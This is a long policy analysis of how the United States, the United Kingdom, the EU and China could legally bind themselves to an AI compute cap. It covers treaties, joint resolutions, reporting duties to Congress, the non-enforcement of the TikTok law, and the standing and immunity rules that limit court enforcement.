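On 8 May 2018 Trump announced that the United States was leaving the deal, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits. He stopped renewing the waivers and restored the sanctions. He did not need a vote in Congress or a notice period. Some lawyers argued that the United States still had a duty to comply because the UN Security Council had endorsed the deal in a resolution. The resolution's wording was weak and left room for the American view that it did not require continued sanctions relief. When Iran sued in the ICJ, it relied on a 1955 friendship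 treaty with the United States, not on the deal. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent.

Lawfare cites the Iran nuclear deal as evidence that a non-binding agreement can achieve a lot. Its weakness was that the benefits to Iran depended on one official's continuing decisions. A legally binding agreement would have given Iran a better claim in 2018, but it could not have guaranteed that Trump would not reimpose sanctions.

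A president could make a similar bargain on AI, for example by approving certain chip exports while China kept its training runs below 10^26 operations. The president would not need Congress, because the Commerce Department can already license these exports, but a successor could stop granting the licences. The president could not promise a cap on American training runs in the same way, because no existing statute clearly lets him impose one on domestic developers.

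A signed document is not necessarily binding. The United States and Iran signed a memorandum in Islamabad on 17 June 2026, and the State Department reported it to Congress as a non-binding instrument.

### The Case-Zablocki Act

Around 1970, senators discovered that presidents had made agreements on military bases and aid without telling Congress. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 required the executive branch to send Congress the text of agreements it had not submitted as treaties. Congress greatly expanded the act in 2022, and the changes took effect in September 2023.

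The current U.S. Code section, *United States international agreements and non-binding instruments; transparency provisions*, requires the secretary of state to report every month to congressional leaders and the two foreign affairs committees. The reports must include the text of each agreement concluded in the previous month and the legal authority for it. The State Department must generally publish agreements within 120 days after they enter into force. Officials must put the substance of oral agreements in writing.

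The 2022 changes also cover some non-binding instruments. An instrument qualifies if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant effect on American foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of either committee writes to the secretary about it. In April 2025 the senior Democrat on the Senate committee used this power to request the text of the arrangements under which El Salvador was detaining people deported from the United States, and the State Department supplied it. The act excludes non-binding instruments made under the authorities of the Department of Defense, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies.

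The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found in *International Commitments* (2026) that the State Department had reported 90 of 311 agreements and instruments late. The department also missed the publication deadline about half the time. A late report does not invalidate an agreement. Lawfare's publisher has sued the department over missing and late publications, and on 31 August 2026 a federal judge let most of the case proceed.

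### Reporting an AI understanding with China

If Trump and Xi's November understanding on military AI is legally binding, the act requires officials to write it down and send the text to Congress in the December report, in a classified annex if necessary. Officials would normally have to publish it by 19 March 2027, but the act exempts agreements that address military operations from publication.

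If the understanding is a political commitment, as the evidence suggests, the duty is less certain. The act's rule about putting oral promises in writing mentions only international agreements. The Congressional Research Service thinks courts might infer that Congress deliberately left out oral non-binding instruments. The exclusion for the Department of Defense could also apply, because the understanding concerns military decisions. But the State Department has already reported a multilateral political understanding on the responsible military use of AI, citing the president's power to represent the country abroad. It could treat Trump's promise to Xi the same way.

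The department's rules require officials to put an oral arrangement in writing whenever a question arises about whether it is an international agreement, so that the department's lawyers can decide. Under that rule, officials should write down what Trump and Xi promised, even if the lawyers then conclude that it is not binding.

The September agreement to set up an AI dialogue and incident channel is a simpler case. The White House published the results in a fact sheet, which The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes. Under the rules, officials usually do not have to report a meeting's general outcomes if they publish them within 30 days. A committee's chair or senior minority member could still bring the arrangement under the act by writing to the secretary.

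The act gives Congress information but no vote. In the words of the Cato Institute (2026), "transparency is not the same as consent". Congress could pass a law forbidding the president to join any agreement on AI training without its approval. It has set similar conditions on other kinds of agreement.

### The compute cap by joint resolution

If Trump negotiated the compute cap with China and asked Congress to approve it by joint resolution, he would presumably sign the resolution, so Congress would not have to override a veto. The comparison of routes below uses the number of seats Democrats will hold in January and assumes that every Democrat votes in favour.

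| | Treaty | Joint resolution | Sole executive agreement | Political commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes needed if all attend | 67 senators | 218 representatives, and 60 senators to end a filibuster | None | None |
| Republican senators needed | 11 | 4 | None | None |
| Legal duty toward China | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Legal duty for US developers | Probably only after a statute | Yes, if the resolution includes the prohibition | No | No |

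A joint resolution would therefore need seven fewer Republican senators than a treaty. Congress could prevent a filibuster of the agreement by using a special procedure that limits debate and bars amendments, as it has often done for trade deals. It could not begin the negotiations itself, because the Constitution gives the executive branch primary responsibility for making international agreements (Mulligan 2023, *International Law and Agreements*).

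The SALT I resolution could be short because Nixon already controlled the missiles. For the compute cap, Congress would also need to prohibit unlicensed runs, create an agency to issue licences, and set penalties. It could do all of this in the joint resolution approving the agreement, whereas a treaty would require a separate law, which Congress might never pass.

A treaty's one legal advantage is that it can give Congress extra authority under *Missouri v. Holland*. A congressional-executive agreement probably relies on the powers Congress already has, but those are probably enough for the compute cap.

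Leaving the agreement would raise the same dispute as leaving a treaty. Hathaway (2008) argues that congressional-executive agreements are more reliable commitments than treaties, partly because a president cannot repeal the statute behind them. A drafter could strengthen that protection by limiting withdrawal, as Congress did for NATO.

### Whether a joint resolution can replace a treaty

According to the American Society of International Law's *International Agreements and U.S. Law*, the prevailing view is that a congressional-executive agreement can do anything a treaty can. The Office of Legal Counsel says the constitutionality of such agreements is firmly established. It relies on two centuries of practice and on Supreme Court decisions that upheld laws letting presidents adjust tariffs.

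After Congress approved NAFTA by simple majorities, scholars disagreed about whether such votes could replace a two-thirds Senate vote. Bruce Ackerman and David Golove argued in 1995 that Americans had come to accept simple majorities in the 1940s, when they blamed the two-thirds rule for keeping the country out of the League of Nations. Laurence Tribe replied that the Constitution's treaty clause would have little purpose if a president could always use simple majorities instead. Peter Spiro later criticised both approaches and argued that constitutional meaning develops through gradual practice, according to Georgetown Law's summary of his article.

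Hathaway would replace most treaties with congressional-executive agreements, but is much more critical of presidents who act alone. *Presidential Power over International Law* (Hathaway 2009) links the growth of presidents' power to *Chadha*. Congress had authorized presidents to make some agreements while keeping a legislative veto over the results. After *Chadha* in 1983, presidents kept the authority but Congress lost the veto. On this view, whether legislators vote on the finished agreement matters more than whether the Senate votes alone or with the House.

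The Senate has guarded the treaty route most closely in arms control. Since the early 1990s it has declared, when approving several arms treaties, that it intends to approve militarily significant limits only as treaties. These declarations do not change § 2573, which still allows Congress to authorize such limits by legislation, but they could give reluctant senators a reason to vote against a joint resolution on AI, whatever they thought of the cap itself.

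A court would probably not strike down the agreement for using the wrong procedure. Opponents of NAFTA made that argument, and in *Made in the USA Foundation v. United States* (2001) a federal appeals court refused to decide it, holding that the choice between the two procedures was a political question. A developer challenging the compute cap would have a better chance with the free-speech argument.

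## Who can bind the government in the United Kingdom, the European Union and China

Other countries that joined an AI agreement with the United States would follow their own procedures. British ministers can ratify a treaty without winning a vote in Parliament, but ratification does not change British law. The European Union (EU) can impose rules on a member government that voted against them. In China, Communist Party leaders control what the legislature passes, and no court can overrule them.

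The table applies the four questions to a compute cap enacted as domestic law in each system.

| | United Kingdom | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must consent | A majority in the House of Commons; the Lords can usually only delay | The European Parliament and a qualified majority of governments, after a Commission proposal | The legislature or the State Council, under the Party's direction |
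| Whom it binds | Companies, and the government if the act makes that clear | Companies and civilian agencies, but probably not armed forces | Companies and civilian agencies; the military has its own rules |
| Who can enforce it | A regulator, prosecutors and courts | The Commission, national authorities and courts | Ministries, prosecutors and courts, all under Party leadership |
| Who can undo it | Any later Parliament | The same institutions that passed it | The body that issued it, or one above it |

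### British treaties

British ministers make treaties under the royal prerogative, a set of powers that once belonged to the monarch personally. Under the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010*, they must normally put a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days, and can then ratify it if neither house has voted against it.

If only the House of Lords objects, the government can still ratify the treaty once a minister explains why it should go ahead. In January 2024 the Lords voted 214 to 171 against ratifying a treaty on sending asylum seekers to Rwanda until its safeguards were in place, and the government ratified it three months later. If the Commons objects, the minister must give reasons and wait another 21 sitting days. The Commons can object again during that time under the 2010 act, so it could in theory block a treaty indefinitely. It has apparently never tried, partly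 because the government controls most of its timetable and does not have to schedule a vote.

Ministers can skip the waiting period in exceptional cases if they publish the treaty and explain their reasons to Parliament. The act covers only agreements that are binding in international law, so ministers did not have to put the Bletchley Declaration before Parliament.

A treaty does not give British courts a rule to apply until Parliament passes a statute to implement it. The Supreme Court relied on this principle in *R (Miller) v Secretary of State for Exiting the European Union* (2017). Theresa May's government planned to notify the EU that Britain was leaving by using the prerogative, which does not require an act of Parliament. Gina Miller argued that ministers could not do this alone, because leaving would take away rights that Parliament had given people in a 1972 act. The Court agreed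 by eight votes to three. Within two months, Parliament passed a short act authorising the notice.

Ministers cannot impose a compute cap on companies by decree either. In 1610 judges advised James I that he could not create a new offence by proclamation, and that is still the law. If the United Kingdom ratified a treaty containing the cap, Google DeepMind, based in London, would have no duty to obey the cap until Parliament legislated. Parliament usually passes the statute before the government ratifies the treaty. It enacted the Chemical Weapons Act in April 1996, and Britain ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention the next month, avoiding the long gap between the two steps in the United States.

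### British statutes

A British government with a reliable majority in the Commons can pass a law more easily than an American president can. The Lords can delay most bills for about a year, and no monarch has refused assent to a bill since 1708. Courts cannot strike down an act of Parliament. If a developer persuaded a judge that the compute cap violated the right to free expression, the judge could declare the act incompatible with human rights, but it would stay in force unless ministers or Parliament changed it.

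British courts presume that a statute does not bind the Crown, which includes government departments, unless Parliament makes clear that it does. In *R (Black) v Secretary of State for Justice* (2017), the Supreme Court held that the ban on smoking in enclosed public places did not apply in state prisons, because the 2006 act that imposed it did not mention the Crown. The British version of the compute cap should therefore include the sentence "This Act binds the Crown".

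No UK Parliament can bind a later one. A 2011 act required two-thirds of all MPs to approve an early election. Boris Johnson fell short of that number on 28 October 2019, so the next day he asked the Commons to pass a bill setting an election date. The bill needed only a simple majority. It passed, and Britain voted in December.

Parliament can suspend the 21-day rule for treaties in the same way. *Parliamentary consent to treaty ratifications* (2018) explained that the Brexit withdrawal agreement would have to go through the 2010 procedure and would also need its own implementing act. Parliament passed that act in January 2020 and used it to exempt the agreement from the procedure.

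### Whether Britain has a frontier AI bill

In early December 2026 the UK government had no frontier AI bill before Parliament. In July 2024 it had promised to seek legislation on the most powerful models, but Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech* (2026) found neither a bill nor a consultation 20 months later. According to the House of Lords Library, ministers have since chosen a "more targeted approach".

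Alex Sobel, a Labour backbench MP, introduced a bill on 8 September 2026 that would prohibit developing, deploying or operating artificial superintelligence. More than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it, but the government refused (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The bill was due for its second reading, the first debate on its principles, on 13 November. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* expected it to get little further, because bills from individual members rarely become law without government support.

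Sobel's bill has no compute threshold. It defines superintelligence as a system that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the authorities, as quoted in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). A training run of 10^27 operations would be legal unless it produced such a system or fell under the bill's controls on "precursors", resources someone could use to build one.

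On 18 November, a Commons committee made a proposal closer to the compute cap. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that the government has no legal power to inspect a model before release or stop its deployment. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, depends on developers' cooperation. The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session and a separate regulator that could pause high-risk training, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. But most developers of the most advanced models are based in the United States and China, so a British limit on training would not cover their largest runs. Parliament could still stop them from selling the resulting models in Britain.

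AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Reuters that Britain could introduce binding rules if voluntary testing no longer gave enough protection, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. In October, he told Parliament that he was considering ways to strengthen a cyber-security bill already in the Lords, such as reporting near misses (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, objected that this plan contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

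On 30 November Burnham told a Commons committee that humans must keep control of AI. He proposed four international guardrails, including independent checks on developers, in a statement summarised in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He hopes G20 leaders will sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). If the compact resembles earlier summit declarations, it will be a political commitment that Burnham can sign without Parliament's approval.

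### How EU law binds a government

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes most EU laws. The elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, must then agree on the text. The Council usually decides by qualified majority, which requires at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. A government that loses the vote must still obey the law.

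The AI Act is a regulation, a type of law that applies in every member state without a national statute and prevails over national law. After Italy nationalised its electricity companies in 1962, Flaminio Costa, a shareholder in one of them, refused to pay an electricity bill in protest. In *Costa v ENEL* (1964), the European Court of Justice held that a member state cannot override European law by passing a later statute. An American court, by contrast, would apply a later statute instead of an earlier treaty.

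Some national courts accept the primacy of EU law only within limits. In 2020 Germany's constitutional court refused to follow a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice on the European Central Bank's bond purchases, arguing that the EU court had exceeded its powers. Such refusals are rare, and the German government later assured the Commission that it accepted the primacy of EU law.

### The AI Act's threshold

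A developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model passes the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations, the developer must also test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue to the Commission that its model does not pose systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission can designate smaller models that do.

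The EU AI Act imposes duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, but it does not cap training. OpenAI could train a model with 10^27 operations in Texas and sell it in France without asking permission for the run, as long as it met these duties. If it never offered the model in the EU, the duties would generally not apply. The act covers foreign developers that sell in the EU, whereas a British limit on domestic training would not cover foreign developers that sell in Britain.

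Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the European market. It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

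In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice on how developers can meet their duties. Meta refused to sign it, but must still obey the act and show in some other way that it does.

The EU would have to pass a new law to turn the threshold into a compute cap, and a challenger could argue that the EU lacked the power to pass it. The AI Act rests mainly on the EU's power to improve the common market. In 2000 the Court of Justice struck down a near-total ban on tobacco advertising that relied on the same power, because much of the ban did nothing to help trade between member states. A rule on which models companies may sell across Europe fits this power better than a ban on training a model that is never released. The EU could reply that different national caps would push developers from one country to another.

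### National governments and military AI

Civilian public bodies must obey much of the AI Act. The Act bans government "social scoring", for example, and restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places. Member states decide how far their own authorities can be fined.

The act exempts AI systems that governments or companies use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its duties for general-purpose models also apply only if someone places the model on the market. If the French defence ministry trained a model with 10^27 operations and kept it for the army, the act would not apply, though it would cover any later use of the same system by police in criminal investigations.

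The EU could not easily remove the military exemption. Under its founding treaties, national security is the sole responsibility of each member state, and all 27 would have to ratify a change to those treaties. However, the Court of Justice rejected a broad reading of the national security clause in *Privacy International* (2020). Britain had required telecoms companies to give its intelligence agencies large amounts of customer data, and the Court held that EU privacy law still applied to the companies. The ruling would help the Commission regulate a company that works for an army, but would be much less help in regulating the army itself.

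If a member state violates the AI Act, the Commission first sends it a warning and can then sue it in the Court of Justice, as can another member state. If the government loses and does not comply, the Court can impose fines. In June 2024 it ordered Hungary to pay €200 million, plus €1 million for each day of delay, for ignoring a judgment on asylum seekers. Hungary did not pay, so the Commission began deducting the money from its EU funds. The United Nations has no comparable way to collect from a state that ignores the International Court of Justice.

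An EU treaty containing the compute cap would bind both the EU and its members. But if it covered military training runs, the member states would probably have to join separately because of their powers over defence. Any one of them could then delay full ratification. In October 2016 the regional parliament of Wallonia, in Belgium, refused its consent to a trade agreement with Canada. Belgium could not sign without it, so the EU signed on 30 October, three days later than planned, after Wallonia gave way.

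### Changing the AI Act

The EU can amend the AI Act by the procedure it used to pass it. Rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Companies complained that the technical standards were not ready, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay in a package called the digital omnibus. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and, for AI in products such as machinery, August 2028. They also banned AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material.

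The omnibus took about eight months, so a law that binds 27 governments can change quickly when most of them want it to. A single government that dislikes the law has far less power. It can try to persuade the others or leave the EU, as Britain did in 2020.

The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold without a new law, but either the Parliament or the Council can stop the change by objecting within three months. The EU's treaties expressly allow this kind of legislative veto, which *Chadha* forbids in the United States.

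### Treaties and laws in China

Under China's constitution, the State Council, the country's cabinet, concludes treaties. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, a smaller body that legislates between the congress's annual meetings, decides whether to ratify the important ones, and the state president carries out its decision. A 1990 law requires the Standing Committee to decide on certain treaties, including those that conflict with existing Chinese laws, and lets the State Council approve many of the rest. A compute treaty would probably go to the Standing Committee.

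The constitution does not settle whether Chinese courts can apply a treaty directly. Some statutes give treaties priority in particular fields, such as shipping. For a compute cap, China would almost certainly issue domestic rules, which have a fixed ranking:

1. The constitution.
2. Laws passed by the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee.
3. Administrative regulations issued by the State Council.
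4. Rules issued by ministries and similar agencies.

A Chinese ministry could not create the compute cap alone, because a 2003 law on administrative licences bars ministries from creating new licences through their own rules. The State Council can create one by regulation where no law covers the subject. Only a law passed by the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee can make unlicensed training a crime.

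China's armed forces take their orders from the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs and which issues its own regulations. A State Council regulation on training compute would therefore not ordinarily restrict a military laboratory. To bind the whole government, China would need either a law that expressly included the armed forces or a parallel order from the commission.

China has several binding rules on AI. The main one for chatbots, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, took effect on 15 August 2023. Companies that offer such services to the public must keep out banned content, such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system. Those whose services could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. By March 2025 the internet regulator had registered 346 services. Other rules cover recommendation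 algorithms, deepfakes and the labelling of AI-generated material. The Standing Committee also added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, effective January 2026.

None of these measures limits how much computing a developer may use. The 2023 measures also exclude research and models that a company does not offer to the public in China. A Chinese company could train a model with 10^27 operations for internal use without breaking them.

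### Party policy

Chinese Communist Party leaders approve major laws before the legislature votes on them, and Party committees operate inside ministries, courts and many companies. Officials who ignore a Party document risk their careers, although the document does not create legal duties for companies as a statute does. The Party and the State Council often issue the most important policies jointly.

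In July 2021 the two bodies' general offices jointly issued an opinion on children's schoolwork. It required companies that tutored children in school subjects after hours to become non-profits and barred them from raising money on stock markets. The legislature did not pass a statute first. Local officials carried out the policy within months, and most of the large tutoring industry disappeared.

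The leadership could impose a compute cap on Chinese companies just as fast. It would not need an opposition party's support or face a free-speech lawsuit that could block the cap. It could also drop the cap as quickly, or privately tell officials to exempt a favoured laboratory.

### Whether law constrains China's leaders

Chinese law sometimes restrains officials. In March 2003 Sun Zhigang, a graphic designer, died after a beating in detention in Guangzhou, where police had held him for lacking residence papers. Three legal scholars petitioned the Standing Committee, arguing that the State Council had no power to authorise such detention by regulation. The State Council repealed the regulation that June. In April 1999 a government bill to amend the fuel tax fell one vote short in the Standing Committee, although the committee passed the measure six months later.

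These cases concerned policies that the top leaders were willing to give up. The 1982 constitution limited presidents to two consecutive terms, so Xi would have had to leave that office in 2023. In March 2018 the National People's Congress removed the limit by 2,958 votes to 2. A limit that a leader can remove so easily is not much of a constraint, even if one could argue that Xi respected the constitution by having it amended instead of ignoring it. Chinese courts cannot strike down laws, and in 2017 the president of the Supreme People's Court publicly denounced judicial independence as a mistaken Western idea.

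China has complied with some international rulings and rejected others. In 2014 the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled against its limits on exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics, and China removed them the following year. In 2016 a tribunal rejected much of its claim to the South China Sea. China, which had refused to take part in the case, declared the award void. It complied when the sacrifice was moderate and it wanted to keep the benefits of the trading system, but refused when the issue was territory. The United States has also ignored an international ruling, the judgment that Nicaragua won against it in 1986.

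A foreign government weighing a Chinese promise to cap training should therefore ask separately whether Chinese companies and the Chinese state would keep to it. Companies would probably obey if the leadership wanted them to, and a published regulation with a licensing office would be good evidence that the leadership did want this. The regulation would be much weaker evidence about whether the military was training in secret. In the United States a newspaper, a congressional committee or a lawsuit might expose a secret training run, but in China the Party controls the press, the legislature and the courts. The foreign government would have to rely on inspections, its own intelligence and China's interest in having the other side keep its own promise.

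Formal ratification would still be useful, because the Standing Committee's published decision would make the commitment hard to deny. A Chinese promise is also less exposed to elections than an American one, since no opposition candidate can campaign on cancelling it. But a foreign partner might get no warning if Xi or a successor changed his mind.

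## Who can enforce a limit against the government

American courts can rule that the government has broken the law, but only when somebody brings a case. Many federal statutes leave bringing cases to officials the president can dismiss, so a president who dislikes a valid law may be able to leave it unenforced.

### The TikTok ban

Congress passed the TikTok statute in April 2024 because officials feared that China could use the app to collect Americans' data or secretly influence what they watched. The ban applied to app stores and hosting companies, but not to users. It was to take effect on 19 January 2025 unless the Chinese parent, ByteDance, had given up control of the American business. A company that violated the ban could owe up to $5,000 for each user it helped to reach the app. TikTok had 170 million American users, so the theoretical maximum was $850 billion.

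TikTok, ByteDance and a group of users argued that the statute violated the First Amendment. On 17 January 2025, in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld it. The justices found that keeping China from gathering sensitive data on so many people was a good reason for the law, and one unrelated to the content of any video.

TikTok went offline for 14 hours in January 2025, according to ABC News' *TikTok finalizes deal to keep operating in US* (2026), and returned after Trump promised to delay the ban. He signed the first delay on 20 January. The White House's *Executive Order 14352* (2025) lists the earlier delays and adds a fifth.

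| Date of order | Enforcement delayed until |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 5 April 2025 |
| 4 April 2025 | 19 June 2025 |
| 19 June 2025 | 17 September 2025 |
| 16 September 2025 | 16 December 2025 |
| 25 September 2025 | 23 January 2026 |

The statute let the president postpone the TikTok ban once, by at most 90 days, if he certified to Congress that a sale was making progress. Axios' *TikTok lawsuit* (2026) notes that no qualifying deal was on the table when Trump ordered the first delay. The four later delays had even less legal basis, because the statute allowed only one. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia accused the administration of "flouting the law", but Trump answered "Yeah, sure" when reporters asked whether he had a legal basis, according to Michigan Public (2025).

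Attorney General Pam Bondi also wrote to the companies that the ban covered. In letters dated 5 April 2025, published as the Department of Justice's *Enforcement of the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act* (2025), she told each company that it had not violated the act. She argued that the act should not be read to infringe the president's core powers over national security and foreign affairs. She also told Apple and Google, but not Amazon and Microsoft, that the department was "irrevocably relinquishing" any claims for the period of the delays. No court has decided whether such a letter would stop a later attorney general from suing.

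ByteDance closed the TikTok deal on 22 January 2026, a day before the last delay ended. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX together own 45 per cent of the new American company, according to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026). Trump had already determined that the planned sale would satisfy the statute, partly because ByteDance would keep less than 20 per cent. The act also bars ByteDance and the new company from cooperating on the algorithm that recommends videos. ABC News reports that some experts doubt the deal fully addresses the law's security concerns.

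The ban had been in effect for just over a year without being enforced. It may still have helped bring about the sale, because ByteDance could not be sure the delays would continue. But Trump decided when the deadline would apply and which deal was good enough.

In March 2026, two software engineers who own shares in Alphabet and Meta challenged the administration's handling of the law in the D.C. Circuit, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump*. The government asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the engineers had sued too late and lacked standing, the legal right to bring a case (MLex's *Trump administration moves to dismiss case over TikTok divestiture deal* (2026)). The law gives challengers 90 days to sue. The engineers filed 42 days after the sale closed but 161 days after Trump approved the plan for it, so whether they sued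 in time may depend on which decision they are challenging.

### A president who opposes the compute cap

If Congress enacted the compute cap over a veto and left enforcement to the attorney general, the president could order the Justice Department not to enforce the cap for 75 days and keep renewing the order. If OpenAI then trained a model with 10^27 operations without a licence, nobody in the federal government would take the company to court.

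The company would still face a risk. Federal prosecutors usually have five years to bring charges, so a new administration could act against the run if the old one had not validly given up its claims. The company could reply that it had relied on an official assurance. The president could also pardon its executives, but only for crimes they had already committed.

Delayed enforcement undermines a cap on AI training more than it undermines a ban on an app. A later president could have enforced the TikTok ban and had the app removed from stores, but could not undo a training run that exceeded the cap, and copies of the model might already be outside the government's reach.

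A president might also order the Department of Defense to train a model without a licence. The attorney general would be unlikely to sue a department for obeying the president, so outsiders would have to sue. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court held that presidents have absolute immunity from prosecution for their dealings with the Justice Department, so a later prosecutor could not charge the president for telling it not to intervene.

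### Standing

A person who sues in federal court must have suffered, or soon face, a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), an environmental group challenged a rule that freed federal agencies from a duty to consult wildlife officials about projects abroad. Two members had visited Egypt and Sri Lanka to see endangered animals and hoped to return, but the Supreme Court held that this was not enough because they had no definite plans to go. The statute allowed "any person" to sue, but the Court ruled that Congress cannot give everyone a right to sue merely because the government is breaking the law.

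An Ohio resident who feared that an unlicensed training run could lead to a catastrophe would almost certainly lack standing to sue. Even if the danger were real, everyone else would share it, and the resident could not show that it was imminent. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court required a threatened injury to be "certainly impending", though it has sometimes accepted a substantial risk of injury. A rival developer that had obeyed the cap and lost customers to the unlicensed model would have a much stronger case for standing.

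Members of Congress usually cannot sue when a president disregards a law they passed. In 1996 Congress let presidents cancel individual spending items after signing a bill. Six members who had voted against the law challenged it, but in *Raines v. Byrd* (1997) the Supreme Court held that a general loss of legislative power was not a personal injury. A year later, New York City and a group of Idaho potato growers, who had lost money because of Bill Clinton's cancellations, persuaded the Court to strike down the law.

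In *Raines*, the Supreme Court noted that neither house had authorised the lawsuit. House Democrats could therefore vote to sue over the compute cap as a body, but it is uncertain whether a court would hear them. Courts have been more willing to let a house enforce its own subpoenas than sue over how the president carries out a statute.

### Sovereign immunity

Even an injured plaintiff cannot sue the federal government unless Congress has consented. Congress gave its main consent in the Administrative Procedure Act, which since 1976 has let people sue to stop unlawful agency action, but not to collect damages.

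*Lane v. Peña* (1996) illustrates the difference. The Merchant Marine Academy, a federal college, expelled James Lane because he had diabetes. A judge ordered the academy to take him back, but the Supreme Court held that he could not collect damages, because Congress had not clearly agreed to pay them for this kind of discrimination. If the Department of Energy trained a model in violation of the cap and a licensed developer lost business, the developer could likewise ask a judge to stop the training but could not recover its losses unless Congress also waived the government's immunity from damages.

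The act also does not cover the president, because the Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the president is not an "agency". A plaintiff would normally sue the secretary who carried out the president's order instead. The act also excludes military action "in the field in time of war", but a training run at a data centre in Virginia is very unlikely to qualify.

### Refusing to enforce the law

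Courts are much more willing to stop an agency from acting unlawfully than to make it act against somebody else. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners had asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from executing people with drugs it had never approved for that purpose, and the agency refused. The Supreme Court held that judges should presume they cannot review such a refusal, because an agency has to decide which violations deserve its limited staff and money. Congress can overcome the presumption by writing rules for when the agency must act.

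Mandatory wording in a statute may not be enough to let a state enforce it in court. In 2021 the Biden administration told immigration officers to focus on arresting terrorists, dangerous criminals and recent border crossers. Texas and Louisiana, which were paying for services to people who remained free, sued because federal statutes said that officers "shall" arrest some other groups as well. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that the states lacked standing to demand more arrests. California would probably lack standing too if it asked a judge to order the attorney general to prosecute OpenAI for violating the compute cap.

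In both cases, the Court left open the possibility of a different result if the executive abandoned its duties altogether. The delays in enforcing the TikTok law may come close to that. An expert told CBS News that the administration could not cite a lack of resources, and called the delays a "flagrant attempt to let a company violate the law". A president who announced that nobody would enforce the compute cap would invite the same argument, but slow and selective enforcement would be much harder to challenge.

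None of this protects an agency that breaks the cap itself. If the Department of Defense started an unlicensed run, *Heckler* would not apply, because a plaintiff with standing would be challenging the department's own action.

### Duties that a court can order

The Administrative Procedure Act lets courts compel action that an agency has "unlawfully withheld", but only if the law requires a specific step. The Bureau of Land Management was legally required to keep certain land in Utah suitable for preservation as wilderness. Environmental groups complained that the bureau was letting off-road vehicles damage the land. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected their claim, because a judge enforcing such a broad goal would end up supervising the bureau's daily work.

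A statute telling the Department of Commerce to "ensure that frontier AI is safe" would be hard to enforce in court because it doesn't require any specific action. If it instead required the department to publish licensing criteria by 1 July 2027, and the department missed the deadline, a judge could order it to publish them, but the department would still decide what the criteria were.

### How far an order reaches

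A plaintiff who wins may get a court order that protects nobody else. Several judges had blocked Trump's executive order denying citizenship to some children born in the United States, and their rulings applied nationwide. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that federal judges probably cannot issue orders broader than the plaintiffs need for complete relief, without deciding whether the executive order was lawful. People can still bring class actions, and the Court left open whether judges can set aside an agency's rule for everyone under the Administrative Procedure Act.

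The ruling would matter most for limits on how the government uses AI on individuals. If Congress required a human to review every AI decision on veterans' benefits and the department ignored the law, one veteran could win a human review of her own claim while software went on deciding everyone else's. The compute cap is different because a judge cannot stop a training run for one plaintiff and let it continue for the rest. The majority in *CASA* gave the example of a court ordering a neighbour to turn down loud music, which helps the whole street even if only one resident sued.

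### Whether an AI regulator can be independent

Congress has often tried to keep presidents from controlling how a law is enforced by assigning enforcement to a commission whose members a president could not dismiss over policy. The Supreme Court approved this arrangement for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). A president could remove the FTC's five members, who served seven-year terms, only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

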